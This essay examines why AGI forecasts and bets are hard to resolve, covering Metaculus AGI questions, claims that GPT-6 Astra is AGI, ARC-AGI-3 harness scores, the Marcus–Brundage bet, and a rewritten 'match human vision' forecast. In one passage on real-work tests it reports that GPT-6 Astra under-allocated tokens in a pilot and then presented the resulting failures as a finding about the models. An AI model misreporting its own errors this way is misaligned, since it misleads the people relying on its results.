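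The settlement didn't end the wider argument. In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of such systems, objected that publicly known examples are a poor test of general ability because developers can train on them. His concern is fair, since the five prompts had been public for three years, but no evidence has emerged that anyone trained 4o on them. Alexander himself found that 4o still failed on a harder picture, in which a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper also had a raven on its shoulder. The ball's color was also a problem. One reader measured its pixels and found about five times as much red as green, compared with about 2.5 times on the fox's orange head. Alexander clearly won the bet, but he had said he was betting that AI would master composition, and by June 2025 it had not fully done so.

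### The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI

Named tests with numerical thresholds leave less to a judge's eye, but they can keep a question open for reasons that have little to do with what the forecast was about. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce an AI system that could do four things:

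1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a text-only version of the test.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can explain. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that "it" means the trophy.
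3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The question text in Metaculus (2023) requires "a single unified software system", so a bundle of programs, each built for one of the tests, would not count. The system has to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem or report its progress in the game.

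*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent. Its difficulty depends on who the judges are, and the clause leaves that to the prize's own practice. Metaculus administrators looked at transcripts of past contests and saw that judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. They concluded that the clause means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling people in casual conversation is not enough.

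By early 2026 attention had moved to the Atari game. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of the four tests on February 14, according to Blockchain News. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schema test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT test, and suggested that only the game was left. This implies that he counted the Turing test as passed, though that is doubtful under the administrators' stricter reading. Blockchain News also misdescribes the SAT result as about 75% accuracy, but the question asks for the 75th percentile, which is a rank among students.

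Montezuma's Revenge outlasted the other tests because chatbots got better at conversation, pronouns and exam problems through training that their makers wanted to do anyway. The game requires a system to get through rooms full of traps by sight, with good timing and limited practice. A program built only for Atari games can't meet the "unified" clause, and a company that sells a general chatbot gains little by teaching it a game from 1984. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the game and the "unified system" requirement as the reasons for betting no.

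A video from September 2026 shows GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, playing Montezuma's Revenge with pauses to think. The person who made the video doubted that this satisfied the fine print. The pauses matter because the fine print refers to "real-time play". If the 100-hour limit only restricts how much a system may play while learning, pausing doesn't violate it. If the system has to keep up with the game as a human player would, the pauses disqualify it. The first reading is closer to the wording, since "the equivalent of" suggests a way of measuring practice. But pausing also makes a game that depends on timing much easier, and a critic could reasonably say that a paused game no longer uses the "standard controls".

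Metaculus had not resolved the question by October 26, 2026. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 17, 2027. By June 20, 2026, it had slipped eight months, to June 23, 2028. By late October, it had come forward more than nine months, to September 3, 2027. Astra's release and the video both came between those last two forecasts, but so did other news, so the change can't be credited to either.

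In October, the middle half of the forecast probability on Metaculus ran from September 23, 2026, to November 1, 2029. Forecasters were therefore giving about a 25% chance to dates before September 23, which was already more than a month in the past. Some may not have updated old forecasts. Others may have thought that a system had already met the four tests and that the administrators might still say so.

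The clause on "real-time play" failed because it doesn't specify whether the clock stops while the system computes. The requirement that somebody test and announce the system makes this worse, because the question would stay open if a model could pass all four tests but nobody ran them properly. Most readers would take the open question as evidence about AI, though it would reflect what people had tested.

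### The claim that AGI arrived with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman then suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had gone a little further before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

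Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra's training and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's post also promised 400,000 more chips. His first version said that Astra had trained on 300,000 chips, but he deleted it and changed the figure to 100,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Huang had already announced the arrival of AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). AGI could not have arrived both then and with Astra, so he used the term loosely at least once.

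These claims are about the present, but they would also resolve forecasts. Suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI within 30 days of releasing GPT-6. A similar Metaculus question about GPT-5 resolved no. For GPT-6, a resolver could defend either answer, depending on whether they counted the president's personal belief as a claim by the company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age.

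A question about AGI itself would be even harder to resolve. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the company has elsewhere described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the second definition leaves open which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with which tools. A resolver has to settle nearly the same points for "match human vision". The Next Web takes "generally smarter than humans" to be the definition Brockman was using, but he didn't state one.

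Some definitions would make the claim true. The research firm Forrester had predicted that AGI would come in stages, beginning with a "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. At that stage, a system works within a specific domain under close supervision, and notices gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that this stage has now begun. Forrester deserves credit for setting its terms in advance, but a system that works in one domain under close supervision is far from what most people mean by "general".

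At the other extreme, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is very probably right, given how badly Astra did at counting in HumanSightBench. Such failures would rule out AGI if the term means matching people at everything, but not if it means matching them at most things, and neither Brockman nor Huang said which he meant.

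### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It tried to supply a standard by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Others are the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, which checks whether a machine could do ordinary people's jobs.

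For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found no direct evaluations of Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The available results vary widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

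The society also separates what Astra did from what OpenAI did. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Crediting Astra with the discovery combines the abilities of two systems, just as the composite score for "match human vision" combines those of four.

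The comparison can't settle whether AGI has arrived, because the society found no generally accepted test for it. It does show that people can find a published test to support either answer. A resolver who chose a test after seeing Astra's scores would therefore be deciding the outcome by that choice.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the case for Astra came from one benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

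The foundation had tested Astra with two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both. The standard harness treats every company's model alike. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. The table shows the score of each run and its cost, to the nearest $100, at six settings for how much the model reasons.

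| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

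At the same reasoning setting, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points, while changing the reasoning setting with the adapter changes it by only about three points. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, apparently because the model didn't have to work things out again. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, explains that Sol was tested with the standard harness, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different one. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Constantin's headline therefore overstates the point, because the harness explains Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% but not its lead over Sol. Somebody would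 have to run Sol with the adapter too to find out how much it helps in general.

Either harness can be right, depending on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare a machine with people, because a person remembers their own reasoning from one move to the next, while a model in the standard harness loses whatever it didn't write down. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize doesn't treat that result as comparable with its human tests, because the people had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

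With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. Leaving out the people who didn't finish probably makes the baseline more demanding, which strengthens the result. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it acknowledges that this has not happened. However, the games are turn-based, so Astra had unlimited time to think between moves, which is the point in dispute over Montezuma's Revenge.

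ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can learn, just as efficiently. The games cover a small part of that because they have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of what people deal with. The foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be proof of AGI, which makes its position more credible than if it had raised the objection only after seeing the 99.9% score.

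It isn't clear that ARC-AGI-3 is saturated, either. A score of 62.7% is far from the ceiling, so OpenAI's statement holds for one harness at most. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also involves several leading systems, so one model's result can't show it. A forecast that "AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would therefore have left both the harness and the word "saturate" undefined. The AGI claims themselves had a more basic flaw, because Brockman and Huang had set no threshold and so no result could have proved them wrong.

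### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a standard that he had helped to write almost two years earlier. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who had graded his own forecasts for 2017, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort them into three levels:

| Level | Tasks for AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
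| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the bet's tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. An ordinary gambler would have to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side at those odds (20,000 ÷ 22,000). An early reading of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. Both men later promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result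 now decides only who picks the charities, and the stakes are weak evidence of what either man believes.

Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, but the first two levels contain only six, so he also needs at least two of the four hardest. The proof task is the easiest of those four to check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how this task was set up, the bettors softened it to a test on 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI must convert correctly. A system with an independent 97% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant evidence, but it covers only one proof, which another AI model wrote. Even if AI completed the proof task, Brundage would still need it to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality.

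Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it. One reader commented that prize-winning books, films and discoveries are beyond most people, so a system could match ordinary adults at everything and Brundage would still lose the bet.

The terms are better than those of the other two disputes in several ways. The tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", but developers may adapt a system to a task within reason. The bettors set a rough limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can also count as achievable when nobody has attempted it, for instance because there is no money in it. Under a similar rule, the Metaculus question could be resolved even if nobody had played an old Atari game properly. The drawback is that the judges may have to decide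 whether AI could have done something it never did.

The judges also have to decide what "engaging", "cogent" and "Pulitzer-caliber" mean. These words are at least as vague as "correct in every particular". Marcus and Brundage leave them undefined and rely on a panel that both must accept, which has broad discretion and can deliberate for months if it needs to. This prevents one side from settling the bet by announcement, as nearly happened with Alexander's bet in 2022. However, an outside forecaster can't tell from this arrangement how strict the panel will be.

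The bet was still open in late 2026, with more than a year to run. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In his first reaction to Astra, quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* by gleem and other members of Physics Forums, Marcus said that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten, as far as he knew. He called the whole reaction very tentative. He is also one of the two bettors, and the lack of known successes may partly reflect a lack of tests. Metaculus forecasters, for example, gave AI a 99% chance of managing one of the tasks, answering questions about a new novel, before 2030. Only the judges can rule on the bet, so neither Marcus's remark nor Huang's announcement settles it.

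## Writing an AGI forecast that can be resolved

In most of these disputes, people argued over words that could have been defined beforehand. Definitions matter even before a forecast comes due, because a change of wording can move the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time, since occupations consist of tasks.

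Different groups also give different answers to the same wording, so a date for "human-level AI" means little without the definition and some idea of who answered. The website AI Digest used the every-task definition in a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025. Half expected machines that meet this definition by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

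A forecaster can give both an early date and a late one. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040. A headline could present either date as Erdil's AGI forecast.

### A drafting procedure

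A forecaster needs to take the following steps in order, though the last one usually requires going back to an earlier one.

1. State the concept in a sentence, including how broad the system's abilities must be and how good it must be at each. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, one of the frameworks that AGI Society lists, rates breadth and performance separately.
2. Choose the evidence. It should be something that people who doubt the forecast would accept as showing they were wrong.
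3. Fix the human group: who they are, how many, what tools and time they get, and whether the system has to match the median person or the best one.
4. Fix the system. The text should say whether several models may share the work, whether unreleased models count, which harness the testers will use, how much each task may cost and how many tries the system gets.
5. List the robustness failures that count. If failures under deliberate attack don't affect the verdict, say whether the resolver will still report them.
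6. Name the resolver, with a substitute, and exclude anyone who would profit from the answer.
7. Say what happens if the test changes, its owner retires it or nobody runs it. A rule that an untested forecast resolves "no" rewards skeptics for other people's lack of interest.
8. Invent five or six outcomes that nearly satisfy the text and ask two people who didn't write it for a verdict on each. If they disagree, the text needs another sentence.

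The last step catches problems that are hard to see in the abstract. For instance, Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. This is hard to check because some games have no ending, some need a human partner and some crash. It's also unclear whether one unfinished game out of thousands would make the forecast false. A better version would draw 50 games at random from those with an ending and a single-player mode, and require the system to finish at least 45 of them.

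### Choosing the evidence

A single benchmark is the easiest evidence to check, but the forecaster has to find out whether the benchmark is sound. In October 2026 Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, grading one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even a sound benchmark may measure the concept poorly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) notes that benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

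A set of tests is harder to train for than a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. By October 23, Fable 5.1's overall score had risen to 166, presumably because new results had changed the estimate. A forecast that "a model will reach 166" could therefore come true without any new model, so the forecast has to name the version of the index.

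Whoever chooses the tasks in a basket also decides which work counts. GDPx, a set of 206 work tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields where its makers expect frontier AI to matter most. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes rival baskets for choosing fields by their share of the economy. GDPx suits someone tracking the frontier, but a forecast about "most economically valuable work" needs a basket whose fields are chosen by economic share.

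A profile reports each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores ten abilities, such as mathematics, hearing and memory, out of 10 points each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics, 4 out of 10 for vision and 0 for storing new long-term memories. A forecast that uses only the total hides these weaknesses. A system could reach 94 without seeing any better than GPT-5, or 90 without storing any new long-term memories. A forecast based on the profile therefore needs a minimum score for each ability as well as for the total.

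A forecaster can also specify a test for somebody to build after the deadline, so that developers can't train on it. An older proposal by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which the AGI Society also lists, has a program generate new interactive environments for each test. But forecasters can't know how hard the future test will be, and its builder could choose tasks that AI systems do badly. Publishing the test's construction rules alongside the forecast limits both problems. The rules would state where the items come from, how many there are, and who may remove one and why.

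Real-world outcomes are closest to what most people care about. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran with better software, so the rise doesn't reflect improvement in the models alone. Outcomes further from the work itself, such as employment or revenue, also depend on prices, laws and demand, so the radiologists in Hinton's forecast could keep their jobs whatever AI could do.

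The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, Epoch, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, yet the team would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A forecaster who wrote "AI will do at least half of Epoch's work" could be judged right or wrong on the same results, depending on whether partly acceptable work earns credit. The team had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If all tasks counted equally, adding it back with full marks would raise the average from 65% to about 68%.

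An expert panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. That is better than letting OpenAI decide alone, since the declaration affected the two companies' rights under their contract. But forecasters shouldn't rely on this panel to resolve a question, because it has nothing to verify until OpenAI makes a declaration, and the companies can renegotiate the arrangement at any time. A forecaster who wants a panel should appoint one for the purpose and give it worked examples, so that outsiders can estimate how strict it will be.

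### The stricter Metaculus question

Metaculus has a more demanding companion to its question on "weakly general" AI. It also requires a "single unified software system", and each requirement must be one that at least some people can meet, according to the copy of the text in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system has to do four things:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions.
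2. Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
3. Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, the set of specialist exams, and at least 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first try.

These requirements hold the system to very different human standards. Hardly anyone could score 75% in every MMLU subject, from law to physics, while a patient hobbyist could build the car.

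The robot requirement keeps people from calling a system general when it can't do anything physical, but it also excludes a system that does all office work better than people. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but handling small model parts takes much more precision. The question resolves only when the last requirement is met, so its date may mostly be a forecast about robots. If each of the four requirements had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four would be only 0.8⁴, or 41%. In practice, progress on the four is partly linked, which would raise the figure. Someone who cares only about thinking would do better to ask a second version of the question without the robot requirement.

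The Turing test requirement needs a pass mark. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question, later wrote another in which at least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five people and one AI, the AI passes if at least half of the judges pick a person as the most likely machine. A judge guessing at random would pick the AI one time in six, so judges could pick it half the time, three times the chance rate, and it would still pass. A forecaster may want a stricter mark, but anyone can calculate what is needed to meet this one. Barnett's later question also requires judges and human participants to have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail.

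In November 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. That is more than two and a half years later than the late-October estimate for "weakly general" AI, though people describe both as the Metaculus forecast for AGI. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has shown an expected date in 2036 under the same resolution criteria. Part of that difference may come from comparing an expected date with a median, because a small chance of very late dates delays the expected date much more than the median.

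Some forecasters think even the stricter question is too easy. Traders on another small market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76%. Its author worried that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could meet all the criteria. The market resolves according to whether the author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so it brings back the vagueness the Metaculus question was meant to remove. It is still useful alongside that question because it separates the chance that AI passes the test from the chance that passing means what people hoped.

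### How clear questions did in 2025

AI Digest's survey shows how precise questions work in practice. Its respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
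| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

All of these forecasts could be graded without a ruling on what a word meant, but clear wording didn't make them all accurate. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so they were forecasting disclosure as well as capability.

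Even these questions had problems. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey began, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The organizers didn't update the figures they gave respondents until some weeks later, so early and late respondents worked from different information. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

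The RE-Bench result was an average score of 1.13 on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. If a question had asked whether the average over all seven tasks would exceed 1.1, the answer would have depended on the two missing tasks. They would have needed to average more than about 1.03, since (7 × 1.1 − 5 × 1.13) / 2 = 1.025. Nobody had tested some of the strongest models on RE-Bench, so a higher score might have been possible. A resolution text should specify how many tasks a valid result needs and who will test models if their makers don't.

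The survey's other questions caused more trouble. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so that question could not be resolved. The other three resolved "yes", with median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they had a clear design flaw, because OpenAI set its own ratings and could abolish them.

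Respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from there, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for only a small part of the miss.

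### The main cost of precision

Cotra noted that the tasks she found easy to specify also tended to be easier for AI. This is to be expected, because a forecaster needs a clear goal and a reliable way to tell success from failure, and developers need the same things to train a model by rewarding its successes. The more completely a question describes success, the more useful the description is for training. Precise questions can therefore resolve "yes" well before the vaguer event they stand for has happened.

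By the end of 2025, for example, AI had passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench. The forecast "AI will match human experts at machine learning research" would have resolved "yes" if it had been judged by that benchmark, yet almost nobody concluded that AI had matched the experts. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

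Results from real work in 2026 point the same way. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. In November two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on the group's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Neither met the employee standard on any task. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were few tasks, all from one employer, and GDPx ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. But a forecast based on the index would have treated the two models as equals.

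If developers have no reason to work on a precise requirement, it can be met later than the capability it represents. The old Atari game has probably delayed resolution of the "weakly general" question, and the model Ferrari may do the same for the stricter one.

The best remedy is to forecast the test and its meaning separately. Let T be the event that AI passes the test by the deadline, and C the event that a panel then agrees the original concept has come true. The chance of C is

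P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × (1 − P(T))

Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of passing the test. If it passes, there is a 50% chance that the panel will agree that it is AGI. If it fails, there is a 5% chance that the panel will call it AGI anyway, perhaps because the test had a pointless requirement. The forecast for AGI is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the forecaster published only the 80%, readers would think they were much more confident about AGI than they are, while a forecast with only the 41% would depend entirely on the panel's judgment to resolve. When forecasters publish both numbers, readers can see whether they disagree about how fast AI is improving or about what the test proves.

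### "Match human vision by 2030", rewritten

The concept here is that one AI system sees ordinary things as reliably as a typical adult. "By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the text has to choose. These terms apply to every question below:

- *System.* It must be on public sale or free to use by December 31, 2030. It takes pictures, video and questions through a single interface, and no person chooses between models. It may crop, enlarge and mark pictures but may not search the web. It gets one try at each question and may spend at most $1 on it.
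- *People.* Testers recruit 100 adults from the general public, with normal or corrected sight, and pay them a bonus for accuracy. The adults see the same pictures at the same resolution, read the question first, may zoom in and have no time limit. They may not use AI. The human error rate is that of the median adult.
- *Pictures.* A separate team collects them in the last three months of 2030 and writes the answer key. Nobody may remove a question because of how a person or a model did on it, unless the key is wrong.
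- *Resolver.* Three people decide by majority: a vision scientist, a specialist in testing AI and an experienced writer of forecasting questions. The text names them and two substitutes, none with a financial interest in an AI company.
- *If nobody runs the test by June 30, 2031.* The resolvers use the closest published tests that measured people and systems on the same pictures. Any part that these can't settle resolves as "cannot be judged".

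| Question | Resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary photographs | A system's error rate in naming everyday objects in 2,000 photographs is no more than one percentage point above the human rate |
| 2. Unfamiliar images | A system's error rate is no more than two points above the human rate on each of five kinds of image, with 2,000 pictures of each. Someone who has seen no system's results on them picks the kinds, and the median adult must get at least 80% right on each |
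| 3. Easy visual tasks | The same two-point limit holds for each of four tasks, with 2,000 questions each: counting up to 30 objects, reading text and dials, following lines, and saying what happens in a short video |
| 4. Matches human vision | A single system meets the conditions of questions 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5. Attacks, reported separately | The system in question 4, or the most accurate one tested if none qualifies, does at least as well as the median of 20 adults on 1,000 attacked photographs, using the strongest published attack that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 |

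Question 4 is the headline forecast. Its probability can't be higher than the lowest of the first three, so a forecaster who gives those 95%, 85% and 60% can give the headline at most 60%. Question 5 doesn't affect it, because the original wording doesn't mention anyone trying to fool the machine.

The margins make it unlikely that chance will decide the verdict. If a system and people each have a true error rate of 3% on ordinary photographs, the standard error of the system's score on 2,000 photographs is about 0.38 points. The system's measured error rate would exceed the human rate by more than the one-point margin in only about one test in 230. If the system's true error rate is 5%, it would pass about one test in 50.

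Testing the 100 adults is affordable. If each adult answers 200 test questions in each of the ten comparisons that questions 1 to 3 require, at 15 seconds per test question, the work takes about eight hours per person. At $25 an hour, the total is roughly $21,000 before bonuses. Collecting the pictures and checking the answer key would probably cost more.

Some imagined outcomes show how the terms work:

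| Outcome | Verdict on question 4 |
|---|---|
| A company's app sends counting questions to one model and everything else to another, without telling the user | Counts as one system, since no person chooses between the models |
| A laboratory shows a better system in November 2030 but doesn't release it until March | Doesn't count |
| A system passes everything except following lines, where it is 2.4 points worse than people | No |
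| A system passes, but its maker withdraws it before the testers have finished | Counts only if the maker gives the testers access |
| A system writes a short program to count the objects in each picture | Unclear, because the terms allow marking but say nothing about programs |

The last outcome shows that the forecast needs another sentence. Since the forecast is about seeing, and the adults have no programs to help them, it should add: "The system may not run programs that analyze the picture for it." A forecaster who cares more about what a product can do for a customer could allow programs, but should say so before anyone builds the test.

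### Patel's forecast about AI researchers, rewritten

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecast that AI is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only a couple of months, from being as good as the best humans at AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) adds that soon afterwards, by 2030 but plausibly as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The essay's opening statement gives no probability for either claim, so nobody can compute a Brier score until Patel provides probabilities.

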